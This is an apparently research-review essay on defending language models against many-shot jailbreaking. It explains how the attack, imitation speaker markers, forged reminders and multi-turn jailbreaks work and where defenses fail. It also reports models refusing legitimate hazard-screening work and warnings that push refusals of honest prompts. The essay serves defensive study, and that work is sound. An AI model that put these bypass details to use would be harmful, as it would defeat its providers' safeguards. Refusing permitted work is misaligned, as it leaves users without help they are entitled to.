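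A few observed attacks aren't enough to train on, so Peng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write variations. Given one successful attack, the model summarized the strategy and applied it to other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each strategy. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then adjusted the guard's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been before training, so that the guard couldn't improve just by flagging more prompts.

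The tests used six attack strategies against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. After the guard had trained on one example of each strategy and variations of that example, the average attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions of the strategies that the guard hadn't seen.

The variations accounted for much of the improvement. Across both sets of attacks, the average ASR was 12% when the guard trained only on copies of the observed attacks and about 1.3% when it also trained on the full set of variations. Peng and colleagues tried four other ways to use the same examples. One was to have a model write pattern-matching rules, which worked well on attacks like those observed but much less well on altered versions.

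Many-shot jailbreaking was one of the six strategies, in the altered form that could get past the original guard. The unseen version used more demonstrations, so it tested whether the retrained guard could handle longer attacks. But the main results are averaged over all six strategies and don't show how much of the improvement applied to many-shot prompts. Even the altered attack never worked on GPT-4o, so the many-shot evidence comes from the two smaller models.

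The approach also depends on someone noticing the first attack. Peng and colleagues assume the defender can identify harmful answers after users have received them, which may be too late if a single answer can do serious damage.

### Most flagged prompts are honest

If attacks are rare, most of the prompts that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless. Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and that a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless prompts. It would flag about 53 harmless prompts for every attack it caught.

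| Out of 1,000,000 prompts | Total | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Honest prompts | 999,900 | about 5,000 |

Of the 5,095 flagged prompts, 95 are attacks, or about 1.9%. Catching the remaining five attacks would barely change this share because there are so many harmless prompts. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would help much more, raising the share to about 16%.

If the system refuses every flagged prompt, nearly all the prompts it refuses come from honest users. A milder response, such as a second check or an added warning, inconveniences these users much less. Because a false alarm no longer means a refusal, the defender can also set a lower threshold and catch more attacks.

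In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a probe sends the traffic it flags to a second classifier for checking. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Without the second check, it would have refused about 110 times as many.

In the made-up example, if a second classifier also catches 95% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the honest prompts, about 90 attacks and 50 honest prompts would remain flagged, so 64% of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two classifiers make independent mistakes. If both misclassify the same unusual prompts, the second check will clear fewer honest prompts.

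A mild response must still stop the attack. If the classifier above triggered the Cautionary Warning Defense, and the warnings worked as well as they did on Claude 2.0, then 2% of the flagged attacks would succeed. The classifier would miss 5% of attacks, and 61% of those would succeed. The overall ASR would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 61%, or about 5%, with missed attacks accounting for more than half.

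## What can be changed in the prompt before the model reads it?

A system can paraphrase, summarize or shorten the user's text, strip speaker markers from it, or add a warning when a classifier flags it. Shortening has the most predictable effect on many-shot jailbreaking because it limits how many demonstrations the model reads, but it also takes examples away from honest users. Stripping speaker markers nearly eliminated harmful answers from one small model, though it would probably be less effective on a stronger one.

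An honest prompt makes it easier to see what each change destroys. Suppose a shop employee sorts customer messages with the shop's own codes and gives a model this list:

```
Message: The lid arrived dented. Code: B2
Message: When will I get my refund? Code: A1
Message: The lamp came without a bulb. Code: B2
Message: You charged my card twice. Code:
```

The right answer is A1, because the shop uses A1 for money and B2 for faulty goods. The model can learn this only from the examples.

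### Stripping speaker markers

Input sanitization usually means stripping a chat model's real role markers from the user's text. An attacker then has to use imitations, such as an invented name in brackets before each line.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by running attacks with real markers and with imitations picked at random for each prompt. Three of their four datasets contained harmful questions. The fourth had harmless questions and demonstrations of an assistant answering with insults. The attacks had 48 demonstrations, except in the third set of harmful questions, where they had 28. Two language models rated 100 answers for each condition, and the table gives the average share rated inappropriate.

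| Dataset | Original model, real markers | Original model, imitations | Fine-tuned model, real markers | Fine-tuned model, imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

On the original model, imitation markers made the attack almost useless for harmful questions. They also flattened the decline in NLL as demonstrations were added. Insults remained common, with one judge rating 73% of the answers inappropriate and the other 54%.

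Ackerman and Panickssery then combined sanitization with the fine-tuning described earlier, in which half of the training attacks used imitation markers. Fine-tuning alone left so few inappropriate answers that the judges' verdicts couldn't show much further benefit from sanitization. But measured by NLL, the combination made the harmful answers less likely than fine-tuning alone did on three of the four datasets at the longest attack length.

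### How far the projection can be trusted

Ackerman and Panickssery's projection that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail at about 256 demonstrations concerns the first dataset. It relies on their estimate that jailbreaks start there when the NLL, averaged per token, falls to around 1.0. Their published figures for the fine-tuned model facing imitation markers fit the line

log NLL = 0.10 − 0.013·log₂ n

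where n is the number of demonstrations. An NLL of 1 has a logarithm of 0, so the line reaches it when log₂ n = 0.10/0.013, or about 7.7. That gives roughly 200 demonstrations. With real markers the slope is −0.011, which gives about 550.

The choice of threshold matters even more. With imitation markers, the original model was slightly past the threshold at 48 demonstrations, with a log NLL of −0.06, yet 99% of its answers were still appropriate. If jailbreaks began only at −0.06, the line above would put the failure point at about 5,000 demonstrations, so the projection is a rough guide to when the defense might fail.

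The 8,192-token context window that Ackerman and Panickssery give for Llama 3.1 8B doesn't rule out an attack of that length either, because Meta released the model with a window of about 128,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues ran attacks with 256 demonstrations on it.

### Would this work on a stronger model?

The flatter slopes seem to conflict with Anil and colleagues' earlier finding that new speaker labels changed the power law's starting level but not its slope. The new labels even seemed to strengthen the attack, possibly because safety training hadn't covered such formats. On this evidence, an attacker who can't use the real markers can compensate with a long enough prompt.

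The two studies' results differ less than they appear to. Anil and colleagues tested the label changes only on insults, and Ackerman and Panickssery built their insults dataset from the same source. On that dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery also found the same slope, −0.013, with real markers and with imitations. The results still conflict on whether imitations make the attack on insults somewhat stronger or somewhat weaker. For harmful questions, only the small model has been tested in this way.

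Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama 3.1 8B resisted partly because it couldn't parse the unfamiliar markers. If so, sanitization should compare less well with fine-tuning on larger models. But their results on insults complicate this explanation. With only four demonstrations, the original model gave inappropriate answers 42% of the time with real markers and about 45% with imitations, so it could evidently follow a dialogue with invented labels when the pattern was easy.

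Alternatively, the model may have refused because it treated the whole dialogue as one user message full of harmful text. On the first dataset, it answered 5% to 8% of the harmful questions inappropriately with no demonstrations, but only 1% after 48 demonstrations with imitation markers. The difference is only a few answers and may be chance. If it's real, the imitation dialogue made the model more cautious than the question alone did, which a failure to parse labels wouldn't explain. Refusal of the whole dialogue would also fit the exception for insults, where the questions themselves contain nothing to refuse.

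Some direct evidence suggests that larger models learn invented labels quickly. Anil and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's activations at real user markers and at real assistant markers. They then replaced the markers in other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant, and compared the activations at those words with that difference. Within a few exchanges, the model represented each word much like the role it stood for, even when the assistant spoke first, an order the model hadn't seen in training. With a model like this, an attacker may need only a few extra demonstrations to make up for having the real markers stripped. That fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking more by style than by marker.

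A more ambitious approach is to label the text inside the model, where the attacker can't forge the labels. Ackerman and Panickssery tried this by adding a fixed pattern to the activations for each speaker's words. Every version was either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that it also disrupted normal learning from examples.

Stripping real markers leaves the shop's prompt unchanged, because it contains none. A stricter filter that removed anything resembling a label would delete "Message" and "Code" and run the text together, but the model could probably still use the order to match each code to its message. The filter would do more damage to a transcript or screenplay, where only the labels show who said what. People who download an open model can also skip the filter, which is one reason Ackerman and Panickssery recommend fine-tuning.

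### Assistant turns that the caller writes

Sanitizing user text doesn't stop a caller from submitting a false conversation history through the API. To prevent that, the provider has to restrict what callers may submit as the assistant's words.

Anthropic has moved in that direction for the last turn of a conversation. Its older guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, encouraged developers to write the start of Claude's answer, for instance to get a particular data format. Newer models reject requests that end with a partly written answer. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a developer posting as cormierjohn quotes the error that Claude Opus 4.7 returned through the data platform Databricks: "The conversation must end with a user message."

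Callers can still write the earlier turns of a conversation themselves. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*, that model saves its reasoning in blocks that the caller sends back with later requests. If the caller has changed anything before a block, the API rejects the request or drops the block. Anthropic enforces this for accounts created since August 31, 2026. But an entirely invented history contains no saved reasoning, so the check would have nothing to compare. The sample code on the same page still includes an assistant reply that the developer wrote.

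A provider could go further and accept only assistant turns that its own model had produced. This would stop many-shot jailbreaking that uses genuine markers, but it would also prevent developers from supplying examples as past turns or continuing a conversation that began on another company's model. The shop employee could still send the list in a single user message, and an attacker could still send a dialogue with imitation markers the same way.

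### Adding a warning when a classifier fires

A system can also add a warning only when a classifier flags the prompt, unlike the Cautionary Warning Defense (CWD), which uses fixed text.

Anthropic uses something like this in its consumer products. Its *System Prompts* page contains the standing instructions for Claude on the web and in mobile apps. The instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, list six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send to the model when a message triggers a classifier or meets some other condition. Their names refer to images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property, long conversations and the system. The June instructions in *Claude Fable 5 System Prompts* (2026) list the same six.

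None of the reminders' names refers to many-shot jailbreaking, and Anthropic doesn't give the reminders' wording in these instructions or say how much they reduce harmful answers. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the instructions for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and noted that important parts of them remain unpublished. The published instructions are good evidence that Anthropic uses classifier-triggered reminders, but not that the reminders stop attacks made of demonstrations.

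Anthropic's long-conversation reminder comes closest to a defense against long prompts. Anthropic adds it to the end of the user's message, where CWD's closing line also goes, to help Claude keep to its instructions. The reminder can disrupt legitimate work. UX Magazine quoted a user whose long conversations kept turning into discussions of the reminders.

When reminders are added to the user's message, users can forge them by writing text in the same format. To counter this, Anthropic tells Claude that genuine reminders never loosen its restrictions and that it should be cautious about tagged text in a user's message. If Claude follows this rule, a forged reminder could make it stricter but shouldn't make it more permissive.

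Developers who use the API don't get these standing instructions, but they can build something similar. Fable 5.1 accepts a system message in the middle of a conversation that applies to one turn and then disappears from what the model reads. Anthropic suggests using it for reminders during long tasks. A developer could also use it to add a warning after a flagged prompt. The warning would have the authority of the system role and wouldn't need a tag that users could copy.

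The classifier can also trigger a response that doesn't change the prompt. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, Anthropic blocks it and sends it to a less capable model. This doesn't depend on a warning outweighing hundreds of demonstrations, but honest users whose requests fall within the classifier's safety margin get a weaker model. For conversations about suicide or self-harm, Anthropic uses a classifier to show the user a banner with sources of help. The banner is useful to a person in distress but doesn't protect the model from an attack.

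A classifier shouldn't flag the shop's prompt. If it did, all the examples would stay in the prompt, but the warning would come between the last "Code:" and the answer, and the model might respond to the warning instead of giving a code.

### Paraphrasing the prompt

In 2023, researchers proposed paraphrasing the prompt as a defense against adversarial suffixes. A second model rewrites the prompt, which keeps the request but removes the exact string of gibberish that the attack relies on.

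Many-shot jailbreaking doesn't depend on an exact string, so if a second model faithfully paraphrased a prompt containing 200 harmful demonstrations, all 200 would remain. Paraphrasing might help if the second model refused to rewrite the demonstrations or softened the answers, but then the protection would come from that model's own safety training. The second model could also pick up the harmful pattern, since it has to read the whole attack.

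Smaller alterations have had some effect on short attacks. *PANDAS* reports that two defenses weakened eight-demonstration attacks on Llama 3.1 8B by disturbing the text as the model splits it into tokens. Many-shot jailbreaking becomes hard to stop at far larger numbers of demonstrations.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) evaluates paraphrasing as a defense against hostile instructions hidden in material such as emails. Paraphrasing makes the user wait longer, because the main model can't start until the paraphrase is finished. A classifier can run at the same time as the main model, and the system can discard the answer if the classifier detects an attack. The paper warns that paraphrasing could harm complicated or detailed prompts, although the average quality score on harmless prompts was 0.305 with paraphrasing and 0.287 without it.

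That average may hide damage to prompts where exact wording matters. A paraphrase of the shop's list might read: "A dented lid and a missing bulb are B2, and a refund question is A1. What about a double charge?" The model could still answer A1. But if the paraphrase turned B2 into "product problem" and A1 into "billing", the model could not infer which code the shop wants. Computer code, poetry and translation examples would be at similar risk.

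### Summarizing the prompt

Summarizing the prompt replaces the demonstrations with a description of them. The model might read only that the user has supplied a long dialogue in which an assistant answers dangerous questions, and now wants an answer to another one. The repeated pattern is gone, and the description makes the attack obvious. In principle this is a stronger defense than paraphrasing, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on many-shot prompts.

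Summarizing the prompt can remove information the main model needs, because the summarizer selects what to keep. If it wrote "The user gives customer messages with codes and asks for the code for a double charge", the main model could not answer the shop's prompt. A better summary would include the rule that A1 means money and B2 means faulty goods, but the summarizer would have to work out that rule from the examples, which is most of the task the employee wanted the main model to do. When the rule is hard to put into words, as with a writing style, even a good summary would lose much of what the main model could have learned from the examples.

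### Truncating the prompt

Truncation cuts the prompt to a fixed length, usually by discarding the oldest text. Unlike a context window limit, it can be reserved for prompts that look suspicious.

Anil and colleagues in effect tested truncation in their experiments on Claude 2.0. To measure attack success at different lengths, they made shorter attacks by cutting demonstrations from the start of longer ones, leaving each target query and the demonstrations closest to it unchanged. The table shows how often the attack succeeded with the remaining demonstrations.

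| Demonstrations left | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Keeping only the last 16 demonstrations would have cut the ASR to under 6% in every category. These figures are for a 2023 model and the basic form of the attack. Fewer demonstrations are needed to elicit insults or when the attack is combined with another jailbreak, so a limit that is safe for one attack could be too high for another.

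Honest examples lose their value in the same way. If a harmless task follows the power law with α = 0.5 and K = 0, cutting 205 examples to 16 multiplies the NLL of the correct answer by √(205/16), or about 3.6. Cutting examples can also remove an answer code entirely. If the system kept only the last example in the shop's prompt, the prompt would contain a missing bulb coded B2, followed by the double charge. A1 would not appear, and the model would probably answer B2.

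A gentler alternative is to delete only the harmful demonstrations, which would leave the shop's list intact. But removing only those that resemble the final question would leave much of the attack in place. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations didn't need to match the question's topic, since a varied set that excluded deception was as effective at producing deceptive answers as the standard attack.

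Whether a defense shortens the prompt may also matter. Kim and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models resisted harmful examples better than a base model did, but were more vulnerable to long prompts of harmless examples. If that holds for other models, replacing each harmful demonstration with harmless text of the same length could leave the model vulnerable, while deleting it would reduce both the harmful pattern and the prompt's length.

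## How much do these defenses add to recent models?

Recent models resist plain many-shot jailbreaking much better than Llama 3.1 8B does, so a defense can prevent fewer attacks. SafeEnd's single refusal at the end of the prompt lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from about 10% to about 4% on GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025). Nobody seems to have published a similar test of added refusals or warnings on newer models.

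### How exposed are recent models without a defense?

In Chen and colleagues' HarmBench tests without defenses, the attack succeeded 10.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. With 256 harmful demonstrations, the rates were similar on two other large models, at 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, gave harmful answers to many-shot attacks less than 5% of the time.

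*100 AI Models against IICL attack* (2026), by the security company Adversa AI, reports the broadest recent figures. Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in 1.6% of attempts, and a version with fewer harmful demonstrations succeeded in 1.1%. The paper says in one place that this comparison covered 100 combinations of model and reasoning setting, but in another that it covered only the most vulnerable ones. The 5,216 reported attempts would be enough for about 42 combinations.

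Adversa AI used only five harmful requests and tried each one five times per attack. If a model resisted all 25 attempts, the attack's true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 13%, above GPT-4o's 10%. Adversa AI also accessed most of the models through an intermediary service, whose filters may have blocked some attacks.

Harmful examples can still influence recent models, even though the plain attack rarely succeeds. An attack that presents its examples in another form succeeded in 24.3% of Adversa AI's attempts. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and colleagues (2026) found that harmful demonstrations written as ordinary questions and answers never worked on GPT-5.4, while the same content in the other form worked 58% of the time.

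No many-shot figures seem to be public for the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developers' system cards, which describe a new model's safety tests, mostly cover other kinds of attack. For example, Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that the model was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6 to harmful system prompts and to attacks in which the caller writes the start of the model's answer.

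Newer models aren't always more resistant. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that one-shot persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5 and 7.63% on its successor, Fable 5.1. Results for other attacks are a poor substitute for the missing figures. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently on the two tests.

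### What SafeEnd added on GPT-4o and Gemini

Each table cell gives the ASR without SafeEnd, then with it.

| Model and test set | Many-shot | PANDAS | Crescendo | X-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HarmBench | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.5% → 4.7% | 46.0% → 0.0% | 89.3% → 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, AdvBench | 10.1% → 4.3% | 10.6% → 4.6% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 96.2% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HarmBench | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.8% → 4.5% | 57.0% → 0.0% | 36.4% → 0.0% |
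| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AdvBench | 10.2% → 4.0% | 10.6% → 4.3% | 88.9% → 0.0% | 95.7% → 0.0% |

On HarmBench, SafeEnd lowered the many-shot attack success rate by 5.7 percentage points on GPT-4o, 6.3 on Gemini and 59.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. It stopped 56%, 60% and 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on those models, respectively.

The relative figure measures how reliably the defense stops an attack that would otherwise succeed, and the absolute figure measures how much harm it prevents. If a newer model really gives harmful answers to only 1.6% of attacks without a defense, a defense that halves that rate would prevent only 8 harmful answers in 1,000 attacks.

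SafeEnd's gains were far larger against the two multi-turn attacks, Crescendo and X-teaming. If those results hold up, the defense would be more useful on these models against attacks that build gradually over a conversation than against the attack it was designed for. But a drop in attack success from 100% to zero is surprisingly large for one added refusal, and it's unclear whether the defended model refuses the request or just loses track of it.

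### How much could be chance?

Chen and colleagues don't state how many requests they tested. It can't have been exactly 200 for GPT-4o on HarmBench, because 20 successes would give 10.0% and 21 would give 10.5%, not 10.2%. Still, 200 is a useful size for working out the uncertainty. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate p measured on n requests is

1.96·√(p(1−p)/n)

With 200 requests, the rates are 10.2% ± 4.2 points without SafeEnd and 4.5% ± 2.9 points with it. If the two tests used separate sets of requests, the margin of error for the 5.7-point difference would be about 5.1 points.

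| Requests in each test | Plausible range for the 5.7-point drop |
|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 to 12.9 points |
| 200 | 0.6 to 10.8 points |
| 400 | 2.1 to 9.3 points |

The simple formula is less accurate for rates near zero. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, gives 2.4% to 8.3% for 9 successes in 200. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) deals with this problem of measuring rare events, which will get worse as models improve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.6% to 0.8%, a study would need about 2,900 separate attacks with the defense and another 2,900 without it.

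Testing the same requests with and without the defense can narrow the uncertainty considerably, because only requests whose outcome changed are evidence about the defense. Suppose that 20 of 200 attacks work without the defense and 9 work with it. If the defense stopped 11 attacks and caused no new failures, a split that uneven would occur about once in 1,000 times if the defense had no effect. If it stopped all 20 and 9 others began to work, the probability would be about 6%. Chen and colleagues report only overall rates, which don't show how many outcomes changed in each direction.

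The drop appears in all eight many-shot and PANDAS comparisons on these two models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the eight undefended rates are surprisingly uniform, all between 10.1% and 10.8%, even though they come from two companies' models and two sets of requests. Independent samples of 200 would typically differ by two or three points even if the true rates were identical. Reusing requests across attacks could explain some of the agreement between attacks, but not the agreement between HarmBench and AdvBench. An independent replication would therefore be more useful than a larger version of the same test.

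### What a judge's errors do to a rate near 4%

A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the judge's misclassifications. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured these for Llama Guard 3, the judge in the SafeEnd tests. One of the researchers labeled 1,040 answers that Llama 2 and Llama 3 had given to requests with adversarial suffixes, and counted 48 as harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of these and wrongly flagged 20 others. Its labels would therefore give an attack success rate of 6.3% (65 answers), compared with 4.6% from the human labels.

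The measured rate depends on the true rate t as follows:

measured ASR = t·s + (1 − t)·f

Here s is the share of harmful answers the judge catches (45 of 48, or about 94%), and f is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags (20 of 992, or about 2%). With these values, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a measured ASR of 2%. A measured ASR of 4.5% would mean a true rate of about 2.7%, and 10.2% would mean about 8.9%. SafeEnd's relative reduction on GPT-4o would then be about 70% instead of 56%, so judge error can make a defense look worse as well as better.

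SafeEnd's results give some reason to doubt that its judge made this many false alarms. The ASR under Crescendo and X-teaming was 0.0% on all four models in the main results, but a 2% false-alarm rate should have produced about four wrongly flagged answers per 200 in each of those sixteen results. The remaining 4% under many-shot jailbreaking may therefore consist mostly of harmful answers, or the attack may produce harmless answers that are unusually easy to mistake for harmful ones. Reading the flagged answers would settle this, and there should be only a few dozen per test.

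Wan and colleagues' error rates are also an imperfect guide, because they relied on one person's labels and ran Llama Guard 3 without the list of hazard categories it normally receives.

### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

The Cautionary Warning Defense lowered the ASR from 61% to 2% on Claude 2.0, and SafeEnd lowered it from 63.5% to 4.2% on Llama 3.1 8B. Although the undefended rates are close, these results don't show which defense is better because the attacks and judges differed. Anil and colleagues used 205 demonstrations, their own questions and Claude 2.0 as the judge, while Chen and colleagues used far fewer demonstrations, HarmBench and Llama Guard 3.

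The choice of judge alone can change which model appears more vulnerable. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3 and got attack success rates (ASRs) from 1.9% to 7.7%. Their human labels showed little difference between the models, at 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. One classifier gave Llama 2 the higher ASR, at 4.4% against 1.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool gave Llama 3 the higher ASR, at 7.7% against 3.5%, mainly because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

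Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an even larger effect with harmful demonstrations. They put 20 of them before each of 50 requests to Vicuna and judged the answers in three ways:

| Judge | ASR on Vicuna | ASR on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the answer | 40% | 2% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, scoring how specific and convincing the answer was | 44% | 2% |

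With no defense, Vicuna's ASR was 40% by the refusal-phrase test but 4% by the classifier, so a defense that scored 4% would look very effective against the first baseline and show no improvement over the second. Wei and colleagues reported 87% on Vicuna with only ten demonstrations. The judge may explain part of that gap, but Nguyen and colleagues also limited Vicuna to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of the demonstrations.

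Two attacks with the same number of demonstrations, say 32, can still differ a great deal in strength. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) mixed harmful demonstrations with examples of an assistant answering harmless questions. On every model tested, the total number of compliant examples didn't by itself explain how often the model answered a harmful request.

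Studies also differ in how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who gets three attempts, as in Ma and colleagues' tests, succeeds at least once 27% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with a 1% chance per attempt, 90 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which system is safer rest on mismatched comparisons of this kind. Comparisons of defenses are most trustworthy within one study, where the attack, requests and judge stay the same. SafeEnd's advantage over In-Context Defense on GPT-4o (4.5% against 9.7%) comes from such a comparison, though the sampling and judge errors still apply.

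### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers can let them reason for longer without changing their weights. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning helps against many-shot attacks, starting with arithmetic. They told o1-mini to ignore a marked part of the prompt, which the attacker filled with examples of wrong answers, such as 42 for every problem. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any given number of examples, its success rate fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. However, with very little reasoning, the model sometimes failed to follow the attacker's pattern at all, so a little more reasoning at first made the attack more successful.

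The benefit was much less clear for harmful requests, where the ASR was already under 5% and had little room to improve. Zaremba and colleagues then reworded the requests in a way known to reduce refusals. This raised the ASR to as much as 25%, and longer reasoning didn't clearly lower it. After reading some of the answers, they concluded that many cases were ambiguous, because it was hard to say whether an answer gave general information or enough detail to help someone do harm. Longer reasoning can help a model apply a rule only if the rule clearly separates the two.

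Later work suggests that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the model and the setting. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning also protected smaller open models, but made models less robust when attackers could access the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, so it may help the most vulnerable models least.

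In Adversa AI's survey, the attack that presents its examples in another form succeeded in 9.2% of attempts on models with reasoning turned on and 39.4% on those without it. Some of the comparisons pair different models, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. It also varied between developers. Reasoning made almost no difference for Anthropic's models, against which the attack almost always failed, while the attack succeeded 73.1% of the time against Tencent's reasoning model and 21.6% against its non-reasoning counterpart.

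None of these studies combined longer reasoning with SafeEnd or a written warning, so it isn't known whether their benefits would add together. They may not, since in Wang and colleagues' tests, adding refusal demonstrations to a safety instruction made Qwen3-8B less safe when it reasoned before answering.

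## What do these defenses cost people who use examples for honest purposes?

The drawbacks that researchers have measured are mostly small. SafeEnd and In-Context Defense (ICD) lowered scores on standard tests by at most 1.5 points, and Anthropic's 2026 classifiers would refuse about one query in 2,000. But hardly any of these tests require a model to learn a task from a long list of examples, the ability that a defense against many-shot jailbreaking seems most likely to damage.

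### Why honest examples are at risk

In April 2024, the month Anthropic announced the attack, Agarwal and colleagues published a paper on honest uses of the same long prompts. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* found that models did better on a wide variety of tasks when given large numbers of examples instead of a handful. Someone who wants a model to follow an unusual labeling scheme can paste in past cases instead of fine-tuning a model on them.

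In-context learning from harmless examples follows the same sort of power law as the attack. Anil and colleagues write that stopping the attack without hurting honest uses "may prove challenging" if the same circuits in the model are responsible for both.

In the worked example from the first section, with C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, 64 examples bring the NLL of the right answer down to 1, a probability of about 37%. A defense that halved α for every task would be strong, because an attacker would need 4,096 demonstrations to get the effect of 64. But an honest user would also need 4,096 examples, and with only 64, the probability of the right answer would fall to about 6%.

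A shared type of curve is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because two separate mechanisms could each follow a power law. Ackerman and Panickssery found mixed evidence. Altering the model's activations disrupted harmless learning along with the attack, but fine-tuning stopped the attack without disrupting harmless learning.

Added text could also do damage simply by interrupting the user's pattern. The closing line of the Cautionary Warning Defense (CWD) would come between the shop employee's last "Code:" and the answer. SafeEnd would insert there a question about bypassing security checks, followed by a refusal.

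### Honest prompts that look like attacks

Some honest lists also contain harmful text. Suppose someone building a moderation tool gives a model 200 comments, each with a severity score:

```
Comment: Nobody would miss you if you left. Score: 3
Comment: The referee got that one wrong. Score: 0
Comment: You are too stupid to post here. Score:
```

This prompt is long, repetitive and full of abuse. It differs from an attack because the abuse is in the comments to be judged, and each response is just a number. A classifier that looks for harmful text might flag it anyway. CWD would add a warning that the question may be a trick, and ICD would put 20 refusals before the first comment. Both would keep all the examples but give the model more reason to refuse.

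Models already refuse some work of this kind without any added defense. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to screen biological sequences for hazards, a task meant to prevent misuse.

| Model | Harmless sequences refused | Toxin sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.6% | 82.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6% | 76.4% |

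Even refusing a toxin sequence is a failure here, because the user needs a verdict on it. The gap between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 on harmless sequences suggests that how much a defense hinders honest users could vary a lot between models. The same warning might have no effect on one model but cause more refusals in another that already tends to refuse.

### Scores on ordinary tests

Chen and colleagues ran seven standard tests with and without each defense. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

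| Test | No defense | SafeEnd | ICD, ten refusals | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (science and technical subjects) | 44.3 | 44.0 | 43.2 | 43.8 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 29.5 | 29.0 | 28.4 | 29.0 |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| AlpacaEval (everyday requests) | 22.9 | 22.7 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
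| Loong (questions about several documents) | 28.4 | 28.0 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| LongBench v2 (long inputs) | 27.0 | 26.8 | 26.5 | 26.6 |

With SafeEnd, the reported average score fell from 33.9 to 33.6. That average mixes MT-Bench's ten-point scale with scores out of 100, so a one-point drop on MT-Bench, which is large, would lower the average by only 0.14. The individual scores are more informative, and none fell by more than half a point on Llama.

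SafeEnd lowered the score slightly in all 28 comparisons, across seven tests and four models. Differences this small would normally be indistinguishable from chance, but chance alone should have raised some of the scores. ICD lowered the score further in every comparison. Both defenses therefore probably reduce performance slightly, and ICD's ten refusals at the start of the prompt seem to reduce it more than SafeEnd's single refusal at the end, despite giving far less protection.

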